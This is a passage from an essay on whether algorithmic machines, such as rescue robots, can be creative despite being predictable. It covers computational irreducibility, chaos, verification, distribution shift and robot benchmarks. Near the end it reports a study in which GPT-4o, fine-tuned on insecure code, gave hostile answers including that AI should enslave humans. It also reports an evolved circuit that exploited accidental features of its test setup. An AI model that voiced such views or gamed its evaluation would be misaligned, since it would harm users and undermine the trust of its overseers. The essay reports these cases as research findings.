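A standard example is Rule 30, which fills in rows of black and white cells, one row at a time. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new cell is black only when the other two are both white. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The rule is easy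 to apply by hand, but nobody has found a shortcut that gives the colour of any chosen cell without filling in the rows above, as Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) point out in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*.

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that all but the simplest systems are mostly "computationally irreducible", meaning that there is no shortcut for predicting what they will do. This is still unproven, and the lack of a known shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Zenil and colleagues think the principle can be read as a claim about what people know. They also give an example of a program whose output could be predicted before it finished. A small Turing machine had produced 3, 6, 9 and 12 from its first four inputs but had not finished with the fifth after 1,000 steps. A second program, which looks for formulas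 in number sequences, predicted 15. Such a prediction can be wrong, because the machine might have done something quite different with the fifth input.

Irreducibility is surprisingly hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye show that it is too strict to call a system irreducible only if nobody can find its state at step *n* without going through all its earlier states. Somebody could calculate a slightly altered version of every state and convert only the last one back, which avoids the original states but saves no time. They also note that no single result is irreducible, because the fastest program for producing it always just prints it. The notion makes sense only for an endless series of questions. For some problems, there is a proven limit to how much work anyone can save. For example, a computer can solve certain problems in about *n*² × (log *n*)² steps for an input of length *n*, but not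 in any fixed multiple of *n*² steps.

An observer with a faster computer can still predict what a robot will do, even if the robot's computation is irreducible. If the observer's computer is twice as fast as the robot's, it will finish the same calculation in half the time. A neural network usually performs a fixed number of operations on each camera image, so the observer knows how long the calculation will take. Turing had made the same point about any machine that moves between distinct states. He argued that a digital computer given the table of those states could work out what the machine would do.

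A machine's behavior is much harder to predict for an observer who doesn't have the program. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

Even with a perfect copy of a machine's software, an observer needs to know the machine's inputs to predict exactly what it will do. Engineers can reproduce how a car braked yesterday by running a copy of its software on the recorded camera images, but to find out how it will brake tomorrow, they would need tomorrow's images. Predicting a robot's actions in detail therefore requires predicting its surroundings, and emergencies are situations that people failed to predict.

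A deterministic machine is predictable in principle, because an observer who knew everything about the machine and its surroundings, and could calculate fast enough, would know what it was going to do. But this kind of predictability doesn't support premise 3, that whatever is predictable cannot be creative. If the observer learns of a robot's ingenious solution by running a copy of the robot, the copy came up with the solution, and the observer may be as surprised by it as anyone.

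### Small differences that grow

An observer wouldn't need tomorrow's exact images if roughly similar ones led to roughly the same actions. But in some systems, small differences at the start grow into large ones. For example, the rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range, with no randomness. Starting from 0.3, it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994. If an observer measures the starting number as 0.3000000001, the error of 10⁻¹⁰ roughly doubles at each step, on average. After 33 doublings, it has grown to about 0.86, which is most of the distance between 0 and 1, and the forecast is no better than a guess from then on.

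Trigonometry explains the doubling. If *x* = sin²θ, then 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After *n* steps the number is sin²(2ⁿθ), which gives the fiftieth number without the 49 before it. Because this shortcut exists, the system isn't computationally irreducible. It is hard to predict because nobody can measure the starting point accurately enough. Ten more steps multiply the error by 1,024, so a measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

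Turing thought digital computers were free of this difficulty. In the physical world, he wrote, moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but small errors don't build up in a machine that jumps between distinct states. He was right about the hardware, since a slightly weak voltage still counts as a 1. But when a computer runs the rule above, changing the last digit of the starting number soon leads to completely different results. The changed digit puts the machine in a different state, so it isn't a small error in Turing's sense.

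Small differences in what a robot's sensors record don't necessarily make it erratic, because many control systems shrink them. If a car drifts ten centimetres from the middle of its lane and its steering halves the error at every correction, ten corrections bring it within a tenth of a millimetre of the middle. The same car may be much less predictable at a junction, where a difference of a few milliseconds in when it detects a cyclist can determine whether it goes first or waits.

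A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when its software makes no random choices. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software that runs it normally picks one of the high-scoring tokens at random. Developers can switch off the random choice by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the token with the highest score. Answers can still vary because computers round their sums, and the order of addition affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Real chips keep more figures, but the order of addition can still change their results slightly.

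Companies process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can put the other one ahead. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When they rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model had been following exact instructions even when its answers varied, but those answers depended on how busy the server was, which users can't see.

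### Too many inputs to check

Even if a network is easy to run on any one camera image, it can't be tested on every possible image, so a defender of premise 2 can't replace forecasting the inputs with checking them all in advance. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸², possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness per pixel. A computer that had checked a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Nearly all the possible images are meaningless speckle that no camera would record, but the realistic ones are still far too numerous to list.

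Mathematicians can sometimes prove something about every member of a set without checking each one, as when they prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined how hard this is for a common kind of neural network, in which each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. They proved that finding out whether any input in a given range makes the network break a given condition is NP-complete. This means that an input that breaks the condition is quick to confirm once found, but a method that always found one quickly, or showed that there was none, would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

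Each unit either passes on its total or passes on zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula, which is easy to check. The difficulty is that 300 units have far too many combinations of states to check one by one, so a verification program has to eliminate most of them in large groups.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easier to check. Katz and colleagues tried their program on networks for an experimental system that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The program proved some safety conditions over whole ranges of inputs but ran out of time on others. A network that processes camera images may have millions of inputs. It also isn't clear what a proof about pedestrians would have to cover, because nobody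 can define exactly which images contain one, the way an engineer can define "more than ten kilometres away".

Testing a random sample takes much less work than a proof but gives weaker assurance. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen images, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 images from the same source. The calculation doesn't cover images from other sources, and images of a burning warehouse are unlikely to resemble the sample.

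### Predicting the result but not the moves

People seldom need to know every step a machine will take. Nobody can forecast the hundredth number in the series 4*x*(1 − *x*) from a measured starting point, but for almost every starting point about 20% of the numbers in a long run will be below 0.1. Some irreducible programs are also predictable at a coarser scale. Zenil and colleagues describe how Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replaced groups of cells in such programs with single cells and could then predict some of the larger patterns. The same approach reveals very little about Rule 30.

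A beginner can be certain that a strong chess program will beat him, even if he can't predict its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, accepts that this is a real kind of prediction. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, knew that it would try to win but couldn't say which move it would make next. Yampolskiy quotes an account in which observers become less confident about a program's exact actions, and more confident about where those actions will lead, as the program becomes more intelligent. Some writers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

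His own claim is that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. He offers a short proof. If somebody could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

The proof fails because predicting a decision doesn't require being as smart as whoever makes it. If a chess program displays each move ten seconds before playing it, a child can predict every move without being able to play as well as the program. A programmer can do the same by running a copy on a faster computer. Yampolskiy could reply that the prediction has to come from a person's unaided reasoning. That makes the conclusion far more plausible, but it then no longer covers what engineers could find out with a computer. The conclusion is also modest,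 because he allows that statistical predictions about such a system could be better than chance.

The proof doesn't depend on whether the system is an algorithm. A club player can't foresee all of a grandmaster's moves either. Within its limits, the proof counts against premise 2, since a superintelligent program would follow exact instructions and still be unpredictable in detail to people watching it. Robots in use today are not superintelligent, so the proof doesn't cover them. But Yampolskiy also quotes the observation that a program can be less competent than people and still be hard to predict if it searches options they wouldn't think of.

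Some predictions about outcomes hold whatever a machine decides. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes among his opponents, argued that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities even for a very advanced AI. These laws also limit ordinary machines. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop. An engineer who knows nothing about its software can predict that braking alone won't stop it before it hits a wall 40 metres ahead.

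Predicting an outcome usually takes more than physics. The beginner's confidence that he will lose is based on thousands of earlier games, all played under the same rules and with an exact definition of winning. A chess program also can win only by making legal moves. Robots have more freedom, and Yampolskiy warns that most routes to a desirable result are undesirable. A robot told to clear a corridor quickly might pile everything against the fire door. Predicting that a robot will get people safely out of a burning building therefore requires knowing that this is its goal and having evidence of how it has behaved in similar buildings and fires.

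## How predictable are learned systems outside their training data?

Records of how a robot behaved in earlier fires help to predict what it will do in the next one only if the fires are alike. Statisticians describe the difficulty with two distributions. P is the training distribution, and Q is the one the system meets in use. Any difference between them is a *distribution shift*. A system's error under P is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a random case from P:

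error under P = Pr( f(X) ≠ Y ), where the pair (X, Y) comes from P

Here X is an input such as a camera image, Y is the correct answer, and f is the learned system. The error under Q has the same definition, with Q in place of P. Both use the same f, so the error can go from small to large without any change in the system.

Suppose a robot has to tell doors that lead outside from doors that don't, and half the doors in every building lead outside. In the training buildings, 95% of outside doors are green and 95% of inner doors are white. Push bars are a slightly weaker cue, since 90% of outside doors have one and 90% of inner doors don't. A system that goes by colour has an error of 5% under P, and one that goes by push bars has an error of 10%, so training will favour colour. The robot then enters a building where only 10% of outside doors are green and 10% of inner doors are white, but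 the push bars are as before. The colour system's error rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9, or 90%, while the push-bar system's error stays at 10%.

### Why good test results can mislead

Engineers usually test a system on *held-out* data, which come from P but were not used in training. If push bars had also been right 95% of the time, the two door systems would have scored the same on held-out data, and further testing in similar buildings would not have shown which was safer. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data. The paper gives examples from image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which such systems behaved very differently once conditions changed.

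The random seed may affect which of these systems an engineer gets. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech recogniser trained with different seeds. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the rates spanned 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Six versions are too few to show how often the ranking reverses, but they show that systems with nearly identical test scores can perform very differently on other data.

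An engineer could train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on a harder test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined whether versions that do well on one test set also do well on another. It measured how often a verification program could prove that small changes to an image would not change a network's answer. The correlation between results on the two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks that read handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for networks trained on a set called Mars Frost.

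*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that scores on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best under a shift without further assumptions. In the door example, an engineer might know from outside the data that builders fit push bars so that crowds can get out, whereas owners choose paint to suit their taste. That is a good reason to trust the push bars.

Trained models often rely on a less reliable cue when a more reliable one is available. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes as the use of a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why it happens even in easy tasks, where the reliable cue would have been enough. Part of their explanation is statistical. If 99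 of every 100 cows in the training photographs stand on grass, early training increases the weight the model gives to grass as well as to the animal's shape. The few cows on sand reduce the weight given to grass very slowly, and training usually stops long before they have removed it.

More data don't necessarily help. A million more green doors that lead outside would teach the robot nothing about white ones. *When Listening Becomes Easier* makes the same point about robots, whose training data often pair a task with one particular room, camera position or arm path. A policy can then learn to recognise the room and repeat the movement that goes with it. Studies of the internal workings of such policies have found that the written instruction has little influence when the robot can tell what to do from the scene alone.

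### Forecasting the average

Performance on shifted data is still often surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of models on familiar data and on shifted data, including new versions of standard photograph collections, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lay close to a single line, even though the models differed in design, amount of training data and length of training.

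*Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that a line relating classifiers' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data can be used for forecasting. Suppose three classifiers score 80%, 84% and 90% on familiar photographs, and 60%, 66% and 75% on photographs from a new source. Each extra point on the familiar photographs goes with 1.5 extra points on the new ones, so a fourth classifier that scores 88% on the familiar photographs should score about 72% on the new ones. But someone must first label enough of the new photographs to find the line.

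In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy without labels. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. When accuracy follows a line, agreement tends to follow one too. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of forecasting methods, reports how well agreement ranked models by their accuracy on shifted data, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Agreement scored 0.926 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of everyday objects, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. The method in *ALSA* (2025) instead uses the raw scores that a network gives to the possible answers. Its estimates on artificially degraded photographs stayed accurate even when true accuracy dropped by over 30%.

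Miller and colleagues reported some exceptions to this regularity. The correlation was weaker for certain kinds of artificial damage to photographs and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes a case in which the correlation was negative. Networks were trained to read handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the answer, and some of the training labels were wrong. When training continued until the networks fitted even the wrong labels, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate once colour became a less reliable clue. The correlation was positive again if all the labels were correct or training stopped early.

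Misleading cues also undermine forecasts based on agreement between systems. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), such cues bent the line into a moon-shaped curve, and agreement was higher than accuracy, so a forecast from agreement would have been too optimistic. In the door example, two systems that go by colour agree about every door in the repainted building, even though both are wrong about 90% of them.

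How far conditions have changed can be a better guide to a model's performance than its score on familiar data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data from several sources, where the source is correlated with the correct answer and the strength of that correlation changes. Over five training runs, the size of the change predicted accuracy on the worst-served group after the change well, but accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not. Engineers can use this finding only if they can measure the change, which is easier for drift in hospital records than for conditions in a fire.

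### A guarantee and its condition

*Conformal prediction* attaches a range or a set of possible answers to each prediction, with a guarantee about how often the true answer will be inside. Suppose a robot estimates how far away people are, and its engineers check 99 of the estimates with a tape measure. The 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, so from then on the robot reports its estimate plus or minus 12 centimetres. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the true distance lies within the range at least 90% of the time.

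With *n* checked cases and a permitted failure rate α, the engineers use the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method assumes nothing about how the robot makes its estimates, so a bad system gets the same guarantee as a good one, but with wider, less useful ranges.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the hundred cases would not change the probability of the data. If the engineers took all their measurements in clear air and the next case is in smoke, the cases are not exchangeable. If smoke makes every error larger than 12 centimetres, the range never contains the true distance. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) uses a similar counterexample to prove that coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true answer, can fall to zero.

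Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering every familiar case and missing every unfamiliar one. If one case in ten is smoky, the robot could meet the 90% guarantee with ranges that are always right in clear air and always wrong in smoke.

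In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore the guarantee when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers doesn't. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) summarises their method, which gives each checked case a weight equal to its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. If smoky scenes make up 1% of P and 50% of Q, a smoky case gets a weight of 50 and a clear one a weight of about 0.5. On average, about one of 99 checked cases would be smoky, and that single case would have about half the total weight. If none were smoky, the engineers would have no smoky case to reweight. They also need to know the ratio of the two probabilities, which in practice they have to estimate.

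Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use a model's own answers in place of correct labels for the shifted data. For shifts of limited size, they derive a minimum coverage, which is the probability that the model's set of possible answers contains the correct one. In their experiments with pictures of digits and objects, the method recovered some of the lost coverage, but the sets grew. A robot whose set contains "person", "trolley" and "pillar" is more likely to include the correct answer than one that outputs only "pillar", but the larger set gives it less guidance on how to act.

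*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the method on real data from before and after COVID-19, using a group of prediction tasks with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% before the shift and from 12% to 100% after it. Some tasks were unaffected and others failed almost completely, and coverage before the shift did not predict which tasks would fail.

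### Recognising the unfamiliar

A robot that could detect when a situation differed from its training data could at least slow down or call a person. Engineers build detectors for this purpose. A simple one raises an alarm when a network's confidence in its answer is low.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can reliably learn to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Learning here means that, with enough training data, the detector's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, whatever distribution in a given class the inputs come from. This is difficult because the training data contain only familiar inputs. Suppose a detector learns that the road images in its training data all have a brightness between 0.2 and 0.8, and it raises an alarm outside that range. It will detect unfamiliar scenes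 at night but miss a mattress lying in the road at noon, and nothing in the training data indicates which kind of scene it will encounter.

Fang also finds that the conditions behind some of these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and he identifies settings in which detection can be learned. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory has been too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well when used. They relax the requirement that one fixed amount of data be enough for every problem in the class, and detection becomes learnable in several cases where it had been ruled out. Under this weaker requirement, an engineer may know that enough data will eventually produce a good detector but not how much is enough.

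More accurate networks are not always better at detecting inputs unlike their training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined 56 image classifiers with a range of detection methods. On average, detection improved as ordinary accuracy rose to about 76%, the accuracy of a standard network with standard training, and got worse above that. A detection method that worked well with one way of training could also do badly with another.

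Detecting a change is also easier than finding out whether it matters. The COVID-19 study used two standard tests for shift, one of which trains a classifier to tell old data from new. Both detected a shift on every task, including those where conformal prediction still worked well. A robot that stopped at every detected shift would stop for harmless changes, such as new wallpaper, as well as for dangerous ones.

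### Robots in changed surroundings

Many of the robot policies now under test are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their developers first train them on large collections of data from many robots, and then adapt them to a particular robot with a smaller number of demonstrations. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared three of them with ACT, a smaller policy that learns one task from scratch and takes no instructions. A real two-armed robot had to wipe a dish, put a sponge in a pot, unzip a bag and fold a pair of shorts. The researchers then put the objects in random positions, and finally replaced them with new objects, also in random positions. These were the average success rates over the four tasks:

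| Policy | Familiar conditions | Same objects, random positions | New objects, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

In the hardest condition, π0 lost 13.8 percentage points, or 19% of its original success rate, while ACT lost 42.8 points, or almost 90%. Most of ACT's loss occurred when the objects were moved but not yet replaced. Testing the policies only on wiping a familiar dish would have shown almost no difference between them, with success rates of 87% and 86%. With new dishes in random positions, π0 succeeded 81% of the time and ACT 12%.

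The change in π0's performance also varied by task, which the average doesn't show. Its success at unzipping fell from 67% to 37%, while its success at wiping barely changed. Some failures were odd. In one trial, the instruction to put the sponge in the pot triggered the dish-cleaning routine. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report 50 trials per task in each condition, and 50 trials cannot produce a rate of 87%. The gap between π0 and ACT is much too large for this discrepancy to matter.

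In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5, a successor of π0, one demonstration of each new task in a simulator and then let it improve by trial and error. Its average success rate on five tasks reached 88.7%. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of two objects in each scene, the success rate fell to 0% on all five.

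Changes of colour or texture did little harm by comparison. To a person, swapping the positions of a white mug and a pudding is a smaller change than altering the mug's colour, and may not seem like a change at all. But a single demonstration of a robot reaching for a mug on the left fits two rules equally well, "reach for the mug" and "reach to the left". Practice from similar starting positions may not favour one rule over the other, so this looks like underspecification again, though the experiment doesn't prove that the policy had learned the second rule.

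Changes of shape cut average success over four tasks from 92.5% to 29.0%, but the effect varied by task. Success at putting a black bowl in a drawer fell only from 98.7% to 90.7%, while success at two other tasks fell below 3%. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the old grip still worked on the new shape. They also reduced the weakness to changes of position by gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice, which supports the view that extra data help when they contain the relevant variation.

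Rewording an instruction is another change that people hardly notice. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and a version of ACT that accepts instructions on 28 simulated tasks, then tested them with paraphrased instructions. The success rate of π0.5 fell by 19.16 on one-armed tasks and 24.0 on two-armed tasks. These are apparently percentage points, because the study gives the relative loss on the two-armed tasks as 63.6%. The success rate of ACT fell by only 0.28 and 0.57.

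ACT did about as well when the researchers deleted the instruction, replaced it with random English words or gave it the instruction for a different task, so its results on the paraphrases don't show that it understood them. The researchers suspect that it ignored the words and worked out the task from the picture. A robot that ignores instructions would pass any test of paraphrasing, but in an emergency it would carry on with its task while somebody was telling it to do something else. ACT also coped much worse than π0.5 with changes to what it saw, losing about 29 points on average, while π0.5 lost between 8 and 10.

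Kowshik and colleagues had found that π0.5 mostly tolerated paraphrases. They credit the part of the model already trained on text and images, but they had also adapted the policy to one task at a time, so it may have had little need for the instruction. Either way, π0.5 was robust to rewording under one way of adapting it but not another. Success was low in *Colosseum V2* even without any changes, at 21.2% for π0.5 with one arm and 12.6% with two. Simulated results also matched real ones only roughly. When the team repeated five of the tasks on a real robot with ACT, the simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones.

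*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a cheap real arm that other laboratories can copy. On the eight tasks tested in both familiar and changed versions, π0.5's success rate fell from 55% on the familiar versions to 35% on the changed ones, with only five runs per task. The older π0 did as well with new colours and shapes as with familiar ones. Counting was harder for all the policies. When instructed to shake the pepper twice, they kept shaking and never put it down. Someone new to the project then built a second set of the equipment elsewhere, and the team repeated some of the more successful tasks on it. The average success rate of four policies was 48% on the new equipment and 49% on the original for the familiar versions, and 50% and 55% for the changed versions. Average results can therefore carry over fairly well to a new site if the original setup is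 copied carefully.

Robot policies can also learn from their own mistakes. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, ran π0.5 many times in a simulated copy of its workspace, found where each failed attempt went wrong, and used those points to correct the model. On a real robot, it then succeeded in 84.4% of trials in familiar conditions and 72.2% with a different tablecloth, dimmer light from one side and objects in random positions. The drop is modest, but the researchers chose the changes, which were mild compared with those a fire would cause.

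A related system handles failures after they happen. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, had a second model watch a robot's attempts in simulation and sort the failures into kinds, such as a dropped can or a vegetable in the wrong bowl. They trained a separate recovery policy for each kind, and average success in simulation rose from 36.7% to 66.7%. If a failure fits none of these kinds, no recovery policy starts and the original policy continues. The system resembles Descartes's machine, with its separate arrangement for each occasion. It has the limit he described, although a recovery policy can deal with many variations of the failure it was made for.

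### Which case will fail

Training can also unexpectedly change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data didn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared.

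The examples may have been underspecified, like the single demonstration with the mug. They fit both an assistant that writes bad code and one that means people harm. Someone who had read all 6,000 would have found only code, and could hardly have predicted the remarks about enslaving humans.

Once researchers had asked enough questions, though, they could estimate how often the model would give such answers to similar ones. An insurer that covers all the houses in a city can likewise forecast how many will burn down next year without knowing which, and that is all it needs. But the people in a burning building depend on what one robot does on one occasion. From a success rate of 58.5% with new objects, they can't tell whether it will fail this time, or whether it will fail by stopping or by opening the wrong door.

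## Can an algorithm find a creative solution to an unexpected problem?

A robot whose usual method fails in a burning building could still help if it found another method. Whether that would count as creativity depends partly on what "new" means. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable, and separates two senses of "new". A P-creative (psychological) idea is new to whoever has it. An H-creative (historical) idea is one that nobody has had before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is being imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first.

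An emergency needs only P-creativity, because forcing a jammed door open with a car jack frees the people trapped behind it even if someone else thought of the idea first. Boden also repeats the computer scientist Seymour Papert's warning against dismissing machines because they can't match the greatest human achievements, which most people can't match either.

Boden describes three ways of reaching a new idea:

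- *Combining* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a rescuer uses a door as a stretcher.
- *Exploring* means searching within an established way of thinking for something its rules already allow. An electrician might restore power to a hospital by an odd but permitted route through the network.
- *Transforming* changes or drops one of the rules, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when chemists took such molecules to be open strings.

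She accepts that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial change of rule allows something new.

In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas, the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people, was the hardest for computers. A program can combine ideas endlessly, but picking out the few worthwhile combinations takes a great deal of knowledge. JAPE, one of the best programs of the time, used a network of more than 30,000 units of word knowledge to make puns such as "bizarre bazaar". Language models now have much broader knowledge, but to judge whether a door will work as a stretcher, a robot also has to find out on the spot how heavy the door is and how wide the stairs are.

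Boden replies that a program may include rules for changing its own rules when people complain that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do. She also points out that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, their programs would never have bugs.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, wanted a stricter standard than Turing's imitation of human conversation, which they thought encouraged programmers to build tricks. They named their test after Lovelace because she denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. As *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) summarises it, a machine passes if:

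1. it produces some output,
2. the output comes from a process that the machine could repeat, and
3. its designer cannot explain how the machine produced it.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) states the third condition more fully. It requires that nobody with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain the output from the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and core functions. Surprise alone is therefore not enough. Marks, who favours the Lovelace test, accepts in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, but asks whether the programmer can explain them afterwards.

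The second condition is sensible because it excludes flukes. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) similarly argues that one new and valuable output doesn't show a creative ability, because the agent must be able to do it again, and not at random. A robot that happens to block smoke by knocking over a cabinet is lucky, but if it finds a way to block smoke in building after building, it has an ability, even if it can't describe what it is doing.

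The third condition is harder to defend because it seems to measure the designer's knowledge. Suppose a robot solves a problem and its designer can't explain how, but a colleague later analyses the network and explains it fully. The robot would then no longer meet the condition, although nothing about it has changed. Even an uncreative program could meet the condition if its designer forgot how it works.

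Defenders can avoid this result by imagining a designer with unlimited time. But *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the criticism that no machine could then pass, because anyone able to build it could eventually explain its output. Defenders might reply that human originality has no such explanation even in principle. That amounts to claiming that human thought is not algorithmic, so the test can't be independent evidence for that claim.

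The answer also depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers of a learned system can replay every multiplication that led to an output and still be unable to give a reason that a person could follow. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that learned generative systems come closer to passing because no expert is behind their output. It adds that a machine should also be able to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the idea as its own, but a rescue robot doesn't need to claim its ideas.

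Riedl's replacement test no longer requires the designer's ignorance. A judge asks the machine for a type of thing, such as a story, and sets constraints in ordinary language. The machine passes if its output satisfies them. An emergency is similar, but the constraints come from the building and the fire, and a failed attempt may hurt someone.

### Search and evaluation

A program can find a solution that nobody wrote into it. To do this, it generates candidates, evaluates them, and uses the better ones to generate more. Programmers supply the method for generating candidates and the standard for judging them. In a *genetic algorithm*, for example, the computer makes random changes to a set of programs or designs, keeps those that score best, and changes them again.

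Boden describes a case from the University of Sussex, where Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly varying signal. They tested the candidates in real hardware. The winning circuit was a primitive radio receiver that picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour also depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The researchers had not asked for a radio receiver and could not have foreseen one. But a circuit that works only beside a particular monitor would be useless almost anywhere else, so the case also shows that search can exploit accidental features of the test setup.

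The best-known example comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. At move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage, and it went on to win. In outline, the program worked like this:

1. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, so that it gave each possible next move a probability.
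2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more probable.
3. DeepMind trained a second network on positions from such games to estimate who would win from a given position.
4. During a match, AlphaGo tried out sequences of moves in its own memory. It favoured moves with good results so far, plus a bonus for moves it had rarely tried.
5. It judged the position at the end of each sequence with the second network and with a fast imaginary game played to the finish. The result updated the score of every move that led there.
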